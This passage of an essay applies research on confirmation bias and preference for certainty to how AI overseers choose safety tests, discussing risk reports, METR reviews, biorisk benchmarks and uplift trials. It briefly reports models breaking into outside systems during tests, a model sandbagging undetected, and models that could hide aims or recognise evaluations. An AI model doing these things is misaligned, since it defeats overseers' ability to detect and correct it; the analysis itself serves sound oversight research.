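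When advisers can withhold a report but cannot give a false one, the participant makes mistakes only when guessing after silence. The orange-leaning adviser reveals most orange balls, so its silence makes green even more likely. The participant then guesses green and is wrong only if the ball is orange and unrevealed, which again has a chance of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The green-leaning adviser stays silent on 30 per cent of green balls and 70 per cent of orange ones. An unrevealed green ball and an unrevealed orange ball each have a chance of 0.21, so the two colours are equally likely after silence, and the participant is wrong 21 per cent of the time overall. Most of this adviser's reports concern green balls, which the participant would have guessed correctly anyway.

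The next table gives the best accuracy a participant could reach with each adviser, at two of the priors in the experiment.

| | Adviser leans towards the prior | Adviser leans against the prior |
|---|---|---|
| False reports, prior 0.70 | 91% | 79% |
| False reports, prior 0.80 | 94% | 80% |
| Silence, prior 0.70 | 79% | 91% |
| Silence, prior 0.80 | 86% | 94% |

The 80 per cent for false reports at a prior of 0.80 is what a participant would get with no adviser. Following the adviser that leans against the prior would give only 76 per cent, so ignoring that adviser is better.

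### What people chose

When one adviser clearly dominated the other, participants chose it 89 per cent of the time. They chose the better adviser 64 per cent of the time when advisers could report falsely, and 52 per cent when advisers could only stay silent, little better than chance. The strength of prior beliefs made little difference.

Charness and colleagues then looked for the rules behind these choices. Confirmation-seekers always choose the adviser biased towards what they already believe, even when the other is more informative, so they choose correctly in every false-report round and wrongly in every silence round. In at least ten of the twelve rounds, 70 per cent of participants followed one of four rules, compared with about 8 per cent of simulated people choosing at random. Of those who fitted a rule, 35 per cent chose optimally, 35 per cent were confirmation-seeking, 17 per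 cent always chose the adviser biased against what they already believed, and the rest sought certainty. Among those who followed a rule in every round, 47 per cent were confirmation-seeking and 28 per cent chose optimally.

People who chose the better adviser improved their accuracy over simply following the prior by about seven times as much as people who chose the worse one. A perfect reasoner would have gained about three times as much from the better advisers as from the worse ones, averaged over the rounds, so the advisers' quality explains only part of this gap. The rest arose because people made poorer use of what the worse advisers told them.

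To test whether people avoided the better adviser because they knew they would struggle to interpret its reports, the experimenters had 158 of the participants make guesses with every adviser, including ones they had turned down. All groups guessed better with the better advisers. Confirmation-seekers achieved 41 per cent of the possible improvement over their priors, and would have achieved 77 per cent if they had picked the better adviser every time. Their beliefs about what each report meant explained almost nothing about which adviser they picked.

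Many participants could describe their rule and recommended it to others, sometimes with careful but mistaken arguments about probability. People who did worse on the reasoning test were more likely to use a poor rule. In the published version, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2021) attribute the rules to fundamental errors in reasoning about how informative biased sources are.

A safety team would probably do better on the reasoning test than the average participant. But its members also have a stake in the answer and views they have held for months, both of which the experiment removed. *Biases in Information Selection and Processing* (2024) reports a survey experiment on real beliefs, in which people chose between optimistic and pessimistic headlines about COVID-19. Those who were already pessimistic tended to prefer the pessimistic headlines, and people who received the article they had not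 preferred discounted its contents. Neither headline was objectively better, so the result shows a preference for agreement but not how much harm that preference does.

### When looking for what one expects is sound

Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, named three errors in how people choose diagnostic tests. Information bias is wanting a test even though no result could change the treatment. The certainty error is overvaluing a test because it might settle the diagnosis completely. Congruence, the closest of the three to confirmation-seeking, is overvaluing a test that is likely to come back positive if the favoured diagnosis is right, while neglecting how often it would come back positive if that diagnosis were wrong.

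An overseer who is 70 per cent sure that a model is safe might check whether it refuses openly harmful requests. If 99 per cent of safe models and 95 per cent of dangerous ones would pass, a pass raises the overseer's confidence only to 71 per cent. A harder test that 80 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of dangerous ones would pass is less likely to give the expected result, but a pass would raise confidence to 90 per cent.

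Looking where one expects to find something is often good practice, though it can fail to reveal a mistake. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guessed "numbers rising by two" and proposed only triples that fitted their guess. The actual rule was any rising numbers, so every answer was yes and they never found their mistake. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that this failure depended on how the real rule related to the guess. Positive testing (trying cases where one's hypothesis predicts a yes) can also prove a hypothesis wrong, and does so efficiently when the thing sought is rare.

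Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 kinds of conversation. The safety team also suspects 10 kinds, but is right about only 5 of them. If the team tests one of its suspects at random, it has a 50 per cent chance of finding that the suspicion is wrong. If it tests one of the other 990 kinds, it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding misbehaviour it missed. Testing the suspects is therefore the better way to start. But suppose the model really misbehaves in 50 kinds of conversation, including all 10 suspects. The team is then in the same position as Wason's participants, because every test of a suspect will confirm its view. Only testing the other 990 kinds could reveal that the problem is five times as large as the team believes, and each such test has about a 4 per cent chance of finding misbehaviour.

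Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, go further and argue that choosing sources close to one's own view can be optimal. They place two hypotheses and a range of sources on a scale of angles. If hypothesis *k* is true, a source at angle *θ* answers yes with this probability:

cos²(½(*θ* − *θₖ*))

A source answers yes more often when it lies closer to the true hypothesis. A rational person picks the source that minimises the chance of accepting the wrong hypothesis. When the hypotheses seem equally likely, that source is neutral. As the person grows more confident in one, the best source moves steadily towards it. Someone who chooses a source this way before each sample needs very little memory, and their chance of error falls exponentially with the number of samples. The model uses the mathematics of quantum probability, which can handle sources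 whose answers have no joint probability distribution.

This result is compatible with the urn experiment. As the person approaches certainty, the best source in the model becomes one that always answers yes if the favoured hypothesis is true and makes errors only if it is false. In the false-report rounds, the adviser that leaned towards the prior worked in the same way and was the better choice. Confirmation-seekers chose badly in the rounds where advisers could stay silent, but the model has no such sources. It therefore supports seeking confirmation only from sources that always answer but may be wrong.

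### Searches that find something or find nothing

A working attack found by a red team shows a real weakness, but if the team finds nothing, the model may be safe or the team may have missed something. An overseer who believes a model is safe, and plans to release it on that basis, should therefore choose the search most able to reveal danger over one that would mostly confirm what they already expect.

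In the urn experiment, a wrong guess carried the same penalty whichever colour the ball was, so what participants would do without advice always matched what they believed. With AI the two can differ, because an overseer may think a model is probably safe and still plan to protect it as if it were dangerous. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that the loss is 100 for releasing a dangerous model with standard protections and 10 for using stronger ones. Now add two searches that work like the silent advisers. The danger-finding search exposes 70 per cent of dangerous models and clears 30 per cent of safe ones, while the safety-finding search exposes 30 per cent and clears 70 per cent.

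| Prior chance of danger | Plan without a test | Value of danger-finding search | Value of safety-finding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Standard protections | 3.15 | 1.65 |
| 0.20 | Stronger protections | 2.60 | 5.60 |

In both rows the overseer thinks the model is probably safe, but the plan differs, so the better search does too. As with Tests A and B, finding danger matters more at 0.05 and clearing safe models matters more at 0.20. An overseer should therefore look for evidence against the plan, which isn't always evidence against the belief. In practice, this will usually mean searching for danger, because few tests can prove a model safe.

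A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found a problem that was there. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agent missed a set that included a fourth incident, from January. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

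Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is weak evidence that the search misses few incidents, because a search that catches half of all incidents would find all four about 6 per cent of the time. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than unknown ones, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Still, the company had widened its search more than three-thousandfold after an embarrassing result, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted confirmation.

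### The survey on automated research

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low". AI could speed up research so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries, or between people and AI systems. Anthropic reasoned that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and so was far from automating all of its AI research.

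Automated tests had become little help in showing that the model could not match an entry-level researcher. On one internal set of research tasks, the model had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks. On another it scored 0.613, just above a cutoff of 0.6 that the designer of the tasks had set by judgment. Anthropic would have taken a score below the cutoff as ruling out the ability, but a score above it left the question open. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools around it. Anthropic reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met this threshold.

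METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found several problems with the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If everyone had believed the chance was 40 per cent, the published result would have been the same. In the worked example, the overseer should use stronger protections once the chance of danger passes 10 per cent, but a survey like this could not show whether staff put the chance above or below that level.

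The survey's wording also favored a negative answer. Its introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a stricter level of safety protections. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this might lead staff to understate what the model could do.

Anthropic's handling of the answers is even closer to confirmation-seeking. Five of the 16 respondents initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It did not contact the 11 whose answers supported its conclusion. One of the five never directly answered the question about the threshold, but Anthropic counted that person as a no, explaining to METR that the person was "clearly answering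 something different". In its original review, METR (2026) said that Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one. METR dropped the point from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

Checking only the surprising answers can sometimes make a survey more accurate. Suppose that 20 of 100 staff think a model meets the threshold, and that one person in ten misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey then produces 26 yes answers, 18 of them sincere and 8 mistaken. If the company checks every yes, it ends up with 18, which is closer to the true 20 than 26 was. This is another example of Klayman and Ha's point that checking the yes answers catches most of the errors when yes answers are rare. But a one-sided check can only lower the count. If the conversation also persuades some people to change a sincere answer,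 the result may be less accurate than the original count. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

A staff survey can give a wrong answer, as the advisers did in some rounds of the urn experiment, so an overseer who believes a model is safe might reasonably choose one that tends to rate models as safe. Most of the survey's value then comes from its occasional warnings. If the overseer explains those warnings away, the survey adds nothing to what they already believed.

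Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure roles in the survey so that the sample would be more representative than in earlier surveys, which had focused on heavy users. Such a sample is good for estimating how much the model helps a typical employee, but less suited to finding the upper limit of what the model can do, since people who use it less have seen less of its ability. METR was especially sceptical of lighter users' judgments about that limit. Besides the headline result, Anthropic published staff's descriptions of specific weaknesses, such as an inability to manage an ambiguous task for a week, and their median estimate that the model had doubled their productivity. Those answers would probably have been different if the model could already do a researcher's job.

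METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, while judging the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. It relied substantially on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of science. That lack of reports is some evidence of low risk, because many users had a reason to try such work and to talk about it if they succeeded. Anthropic's internal data on how staff used the model, and examples of the model's mistakes, also pointed towards low risk. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

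In the February report, Anthropic's best estimate was that AI progress had been fairly steady over the previous year, though it had low confidence in this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the pace again with much more access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The faster period therefore began before the February report. Anthropic could have missed this without being careless, because a few months of faster progress are hard to distinguish from noise. Even in October, METR found that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic was therefore likely to find "steady" progress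 whether or not an acceleration had just started.

### The case on misalignment

The argument about misalignment depends even more on the absence of evidence. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers would reject, perhaps by sabotaging safety research. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes this argument in eight claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which are roughly the abilities a model would need to hide such aims from monitoring. Others are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to exist unnoticed.

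A clean audit is less reassuring if the model is good at hiding its aims. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim. If the model is bad at hiding, an audit might expose such an aim 90 per cent of the time, and a clean result would lower the chance of danger to about 1 per cent. If the model is good at hiding, the audit might expose the aim only 10 per cent of the time, and a clean result would leave the chance at about 9 per cent. The auditors would see the same clean result in both cases, so they need separate evidence of how well the model can hide.

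In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now, but he is not impressed by the evidence for it. Much of that evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise as tests. He argues that this awareness would undermine an alignment audit far more if the model were dangerously misaligned. If so, the audit would be least sensitive to the models it is meant to catch, and testing harmless models would not reveal the problem. He notes that evidence from inside the model offers some reassurance, and that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

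He also asks whether Anthropic would notice a problem, given how long the cybersecurity incidents went undetected. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. So finding no problems during those months was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

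METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

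Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because its models' abilities were limited, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. Limited ability is a sounder basis because evidence about ability usually looks different when risk is higher, since a more capable model completes harder tasks. This doesn't hold if a model deliberately underperforms, which OpenAI's Astra could do undetected when researchers pushed it to. An argument from limited ability also gets weaker with each release, because models keep improving.

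None of this proves that Anthropic was confirmation-seeking. Proving that would require finding a more informative test that the company knew about and passed over for one more likely to confirm what it believed. Such a test is hard to name for misalignment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the existing alignment benchmarks. An overseer with only poor tests available may choose the best of them and still end up with weak evidence.

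The survey is harder to excuse, because better versions were easy to design. METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an answer for "very unlikely", such as a chance below 1 per cent. Adding that answer would have taken almost no effort. It could have been left out because of haste, commercial motives or the habit of asking whether something is more likely than not.

Anthropic's later conduct also fits poorly with a simple preference for good news. In August it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low but not negligible" to "low". Mowshowitz says the company's own argument supported "very low" and that it chose the higher rating because of its uncertainty. He also credits it with disclosing alarming information it did not have to reveal. In November, Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met.

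## Preferring tests that promise certainty

A score below 0.6 on one of Anthropic's internal research tests would have ruled out the ability that worried the company. The company instead relied on a staff survey, which could only make that ability seem more or less likely. Most people would probably prefer a test that can settle the question, and sometimes they would be right. But in laboratory experiments, people pay too much for a chance of certainty and too little for ordinary gains in accuracy.

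Suppose two states are equally likely and a signal is correct with probability *q*. A person who guesses without the signal is right half the time, and a person who follows it is right with probability *q*, so the signal raises the chance of being right by *q* − 0.5. A signal that is right 60 per cent of the time adds 0.1, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time adds four times as much, 0.4. Going from 90 per cent to complete certainty adds another 0.1, the same as going from 60 to 70 per cent.

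### How people price accuracy

Ambuehl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, studied how much laboratory participants valued imperfect information before making a decision. Participants' valuations rose too little as signals became more informative, so they undervalued the best signals. They also disproportionately preferred signals that might provide certainty.

Both biases could come from a single mistake in judging how informative a signal is. The next table gives an invented example of a person who overrates weak signals, underrates strong ones, and correctly judges signals that give certainty.

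| Signal is right | True gain | Person treats it as right | Gain the person expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 65% | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 80% | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |

This person would pay only twice as much for the 90 per cent signal as for the 60 per cent one, although it is worth four times as much. They would then pay two-thirds more to go from 90 per cent to certainty, although that step adds only a quarter to the signal's value. They do this because they misjudge the value of every signal that is less than certain, not because they especially value certainty.

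Ambuehl and Li favour an explanation of this kind. In one version of their abstract, they attribute the biases "mainly" to faulty updating of beliefs. In another, they say "entirely" and reject unusual attitudes to risk as the cause. The cause matters in practice because seeing the arithmetic may help someone who misreads evidence choose better, but may not help someone who simply hates being left in doubt.

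In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), participants could buy up to three signals, and they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. When each signal had a strength of 0.73, the best choice was to buy all three, but 81 per cent of participants bought fewer. Part of this is an artefact of the cap, since nobody could err by buying more than three. But the cap can't explain why more people bought none or one than bought two or three. There was also suggestive evidence that participants whose beliefs moved further when they saw a signal bought more signals.

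A technically trained safety team might do no better on this particular error. Ambuehl and Li found that people differ consistently in how much evidence changes their beliefs, and that these differences are unrelated to the study's proxies for mathematical aptitude.

A preference for certainty does harm when it leads someone to choose a worse test. When two answers are equally likely, a guess is right 50 per cent of the time. A test that reveals the truth 30 per cent of the time and otherwise gives no information raises this to 65 per cent, a gain of 15 percentage points. A test that always gives an answer and is right 80 per cent of the time produces a gain of 30 points, although it never settles the question. The certainty-seekers whom Charness and colleagues identified in their urn experiment, a minority, would choose the first test even though it is half as valuable.

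### Trusting the more reliable source

A related mistake is to judge a source by how often it errs, without asking whether its answers could change the decision. In *Audi Alteram Partem*, Montanari and Nunnari (2023) recruited 201 Americans online to guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of ten, of which either six or eight were blue. Before guessing, each participant consulted one of two experts. An informed expert reported the true colour, while an uninformed one always reported its own favourite, which was blue for one expert and red for the other. Participants knew how often each expert was informed.

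For some participants, both experts were informed half the time. For others, the red-leaning expert was informed 70 per cent of the time and the blue-leaning one 30 per cent. The accuracy figures below are for someone who uses the reports perfectly.

| Experts | Blue balls | Accuracy with blue-leaning expert | Accuracy with red-leaning expert | Choices of blue-leaning expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
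| Equally reliable | 6 of 10 | 80% | 70% | 66% |
| Equally reliable | 8 of 10 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Red-leaning more reliable | 6 of 10 | 72% | 82% | 24% |
| Red-leaning more reliable | 8 of 10 | 86% | 80% | 24% |

In the last row, the more reliable expert is useless, like Test B at the higher prior, because blue is the better guess whatever the expert reports. If it reports blue, the ball is certainly blue. It reports red either because the ball is red, which happens 20 per cent of the time, or because the ball is blue and the expert is uninformed, which happens 24 per cent of the time. Yet participants consulted it in about three-quarters of rounds, just as they did when only six balls were blue and this expert was the better choice.

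Participants also believed it too readily, following 68 per cent of its red reports when they should have ignored them all. In this treatment, guesses were 3.4 percentage points less accurate than if everyone had skipped the experts and guessed blue. Choosing the right expert and using its reports well would have added 7.7 points.

Most participants were not looking for certainty, although this result could suggest that they were. A report against an expert's own leaning is conclusive, and in the last row the red-leaning expert gives such a report 56 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the other. But when the experts were equally reliable and there were eight blue balls, the red-leaning expert was still four times as likely to give a conclusive report, and participants chose it in only 30 per cent of rounds. Montanari and Nunnari suggest that participants followed a cruder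 rule, picking the more reliable source and giving too little weight to what they already knew. Only 47 per cent of participants answered all three comprehension questions correctly, but those who did showed the same pattern of choices.

The experiment also gives reason to doubt that people always recognise certainty. When the blue-leaning expert reported red, the ball had to be red, but participants had to work this out for themselves, and they followed the report only 83 per cent of the time. People may be more likely to choose a test if they are told its result will be certain than if they have to work that out.

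### Certainty about good news

People also care which conclusion a test can make certain. Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond studied this in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, using information that nobody could act on. In their first experiment, 700 people at the University of Michigan each had an even chance of winning $10, determined by a die that an experimenter had already rolled and covered with a cup. About half an hour before one of the participants lifted the cup, everyone chose what sort of clue to see. No clue could change the outcome, so any preference had to come from how people expected the clue to make them feel.

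One clue gave good news to half the winners and to none of the losers, so good news proved that a person had won, while bad news still left a one in three chance of winning. The other clue gave bad news to half the losers and to none of the winners, so bad news proved that a person had lost. Of those offered this pair, 79 per cent preferred the clue that could prove a win. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, because the screen displayed the chance of winning after each possible clue.

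Complete information was less popular than a clue that could prove a win. When the alternative was a worthless clue, 87 per cent chose the clue that could prove a win, and 70 per cent chose one that revealed the outcome outright. People would have needed an average of 24.2 cents to give up the first clue, but only 7.6 cents to give up the second. The second average is low partly because it includes people who would have needed payment to learn the outcome.

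A love of certainty doesn't fully explain these choices, because it would have put full information first. People also liked clues that leaned towards good news without proving anything. In one pair, 67 per cent of participants chose such a clue over its mirror image, although it could raise the chance of winning to only 75 per cent. In a second experiment with 250 people, 81 per cent of those offered the same pair made the same choice. The preference had limits. Among participants who wanted to know the outcome early, about two-thirds chose a more informative clue over one that leaned towards good news.

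These experiments don't apply directly to overseers, who can act on a test result. But they suggest that overseers might too often choose tests that can prove a model safe but can never quite prove it dangerous. Many tests of biological risk were of this kind.

### Benchmarks for biological risk

The most detailed account of how companies tested for biological risk, now eighteen months old, is Ho and Berg's (2025) *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Berg examined the published records of eight AI companies. Benchmarks, which they defined as closed questions that a computer could mark, made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. They found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any biological-risk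 evaluations.

The three most common benchmarks differ considerably in how closely their questions match the real danger. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, many of which resemble a science quiz. LAB-Bench tests general research skills. In one part, the model must find errors planted in published laboratory protocols, although an attacker could look up the correct protocol. The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers practical problems that arise in virus experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities.

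By June 2025, models had largely saturated the first two. In Ho and Berg's wider data, scores on most public biology benchmarks rose from mostly below those of human experts in early 2023 to clearly above them. This left companies with precise results that were hard to interpret. A low score had been good evidence that a model added little risk, but a high score was "highly ambiguous", because a model may answer questions well and still be of little use to someone trying to make a weapon.

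So a low score on a benchmark of this kind could be near-conclusive good news, while a high score left the question open. That may have made the benchmark attractive for the reason Masatlioglu and colleagues describe. An overseer who already plans stronger protections also has a good reason to use it, because they gain only from a trustworthy all-clear. But once every new model scores highly, the benchmark can no longer provide an all-clear, which was the one thing it did well.

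Invented figures show how quickly the value falls. The costs and the prior of 0.20 are those of the earlier worked example. Suppose every dangerous model and 30 per cent of safe ones score highly on a benchmark. The benchmark then clears 56 per cent of all models and saves the 10 that stronger protections would cost for each model cleared, so its value is 5.6. If models improve until 95 per cent of safe ones score highly, the benchmark clears only 4 per cent and its value falls to 0.4, even though its questions and marking are as clean as before.

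The companies had largely not tested for two physical obstacles. One is the hand skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work, which written questions can hardly measure. The other is access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg thought sceptics may overstate the importance of hand skill, since virologists do not rank it far above other obstacles, but they expected that only physical trials would settle the question.

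Outsiders could tell what a benchmark had measured, but noisier tests could be harder to interpret. Anthropic ran an uplift trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and it set a threshold of a fivefold improvement over what people could do with the internet alone. The internet group's baseline was 25 per cent, which put the threshold at 125 per cent, and the published description did not explain whether scores could exceed 100 per cent. Companies have reasons to keep details of such trials secret, but Ho and Berg doubted that secrecy explained all the missing details.

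Anthropic does not seem to have needed certainty when it made its decision. It could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, so it applied stronger protections as a precaution. Ho and Berg judged this largely justified, even though they did not think the evaluations gave strong evidence that the model could help amateurs build a weapon. As in the worked example, stronger protections can be right even when the evidence is far from proof.

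### What the uplift trials found

Since then, researchers have run the kind of trial that was missing. Earlier hands-on studies were small, such as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study of people who had never worked in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reported the largest public randomised trial of the question, in which novices with or without access to large language models attempted five laboratory tasks that together imitate the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their analysis plan before learning who was in which group, and independent judges assessed the results.

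The models of the time did not give the novices a clear advantage. In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a large advantage for work done at a computer. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

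The two trials used different tasks and may have used different models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of physical work. Still, someone who saw only the computer-based result could easily have expected a large effect in the laboratory, which is why an overseer should not infer laboratory ability directly from a score for written answers.

It is also easy to read too much into a laboratory result of "no significant difference". Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 20 to 30 per cent, and a trial has 100 people in each group. The trial would typically find a difference of 10 points with a margin of error of about 12, so it would fail to detect the effect more often than not. A finding of no significant difference would then be weak evidence of safety. An overseer should still adjust their estimate of the risk somewhat, which is harder than treating the result as a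 pass or dismissing it as inconclusive.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, work by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed the laboratory novices' conversations with the models to find out why the novices had gained so little. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice. In one illustration, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method of joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right. Incorrect advice therefore held the novices back as well as lack of hand skill, and this problem has been shrinking as models improve.

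This makes the trial's result much less reassuring about current models. A novice with better advice might still fail, but the old result can't show that. Benchmarks stop being useful once models saturate them, but a trial can be out of date before its results appear, because it takes months and companies may replace the models it tested in the meantime.

Researchers also disagree about how much another laboratory trial would add. The 2025 pilot study treated skill at complex procedures as one of the main barriers to misuse. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, however, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills. If they are right, good advice matters more than practice, and a demanding written test of that advice would measure much of the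 risk. If the pilot's premise is right, the results of that test could be alarming even if the real danger was modest. A trial comparing accurate advice with no advice would help settle this, which is a reason to run one even if its results for any single model are out of date.

Newer company tests rely somewhat less on quiz questions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three that OpenAI used in November. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model can predict if experiments will support a hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and accuracy and novelty are scored separately. In a third test, by Sequitur Research, the model tries to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

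These tests are closer to real research than a multiple-choice quiz is, but their results are somewhat less clear-cut. If a model got 14 of Bio-Probe's 21 results right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 83 per cent. OpenAI labels Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench exploratory. An overseer who cared mainly about clear answers would probably not have chosen them. All three tests are still run on a computer, however, and they measure what the model can do by itself more than what it adds to a novice's abilities. The gap between such measurements and an estimate of real-world risk is large enough that a review by Turner (2026), *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, is mainly about it.

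### Thrift or a taste for certainty

Low cost is a simpler explanation than bias for the heavy use of benchmarks. A company can run one in hours, repeat it on every version of a model and compare the scores over time. Ho and Berg count that comparability among the main virtues of benchmarks, and they were not surprised that companies had not included physical laboratory trials, given the cost. They also weight every test equally in their percentages, but a company could run four quick benchmarks and one large trial, then base its whole decision on the trial.

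The analogy with the experiments is weak in another way. Participants who paid extra wanted to be certain of the answer to their question, whereas a benchmark's precise score can leave the overseer just as unsure whether the model is dangerous. The bias can explain the choice of benchmarks only if overseers mistake a precise score for certainty about the danger. People who design evaluations professionally know the difference, but a senior manager with a page of results and an hour to decide may overlook it.

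A limited budget can justify choosing a benchmark even when a trial is more valuable. The saturated benchmark from the earlier example is worth 0.4. If it costs 0.1, it returns four times its cost. An uplift trial that flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of safe ones is worth 2.8 at the same prior. If it costs 2, it returns only 1.4 times its cost. An overseer with a budget of 2 and twenty separate decisions to make could run twenty such benchmarks, worth 8 in total, or one trial, worth 2.8.

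For a single decision, however, the trial is the better choice, with a gain of 0.8 after costs compared with 0.3 for the benchmark. The overseer can't make up the difference by rerunning the benchmark, since the same questions on the same model will give much the same score. Value per unit of cost is a good guide only when the money saved can buy something else worthwhile. But the trial must finish before the decision, and with new models arriving every few weeks, it often won't.

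Cheap tests can also help an overseer decide when to run expensive ones. In the example, the fresh benchmark cleared 56 per cent of models, so an overseer could have run the trial only on the remaining 44 per cent. Once the benchmark saturated, 96 per cent of models would need the trial. An overseer who wants to save money should then replace the benchmark with a harder one.

Even spending heavily for near-certainty can be reasonable, because when the stakes are very high, only a test that almost never misses a problem has any value. An overseer might then reject a noisy trial for that reason alone, without being biased.

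To distinguish thrift from a taste for certainty, someone could offer safety staff the two tests described earlier, with the same price and delay, for a decision at even odds. The first test reveals the truth 30 per cent of the time and otherwise gives no information, and the second is right 80 per cent of the time. The first is worth half as much, so thrift gives no reason to choose it. If staff chose it anyway, and still did so after seeing both gains worked out, the cause would be a taste for certainty. If they switched to the second test after seeing the gains, the more likely cause of their original choice would be the faulty updating that Ambuehl and Li describe.

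Real decisions allow a rougher version of the same check. When outside researchers publish an uplift trial, its result costs a company almost nothing. An overseer who had not run a trial only because of its cost should now use the published one, adjusting the estimate of danger by as much as the trial's error rates warrant, while an overseer who prefers certainty would tend to dismiss it as inconclusive and go back to the benchmark scores. The trial would have to cover models of the same generation, because ignoring a trial of last year's models may simply be good judgment.

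## How tests are combined into a suite

Overseers nearly always run several tests on a model, so they have to choose an evaluation suite, the set of tests they run together. The best suite doesn't always contain the best individual tests, because two good tests may catch the same dangerous models and miss the same ones. A company that adds an uplift trial to its benchmarks, for example, gains only the information that the benchmarks didn't already provide.

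### Choosing between pairs of sources

Guan (2024), in *Experimental Studies on Information Economics*, examined whether people take such overlap into account. In a laboratory experiment, 100 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, saw ten triangles and ten circles on a screen and guessed which shape a computer had picked at random. A correct guess could earn them $12. Before guessing, they consulted sources of information, each of which divided the 20 objects into groups and showed which group contained the picked object.

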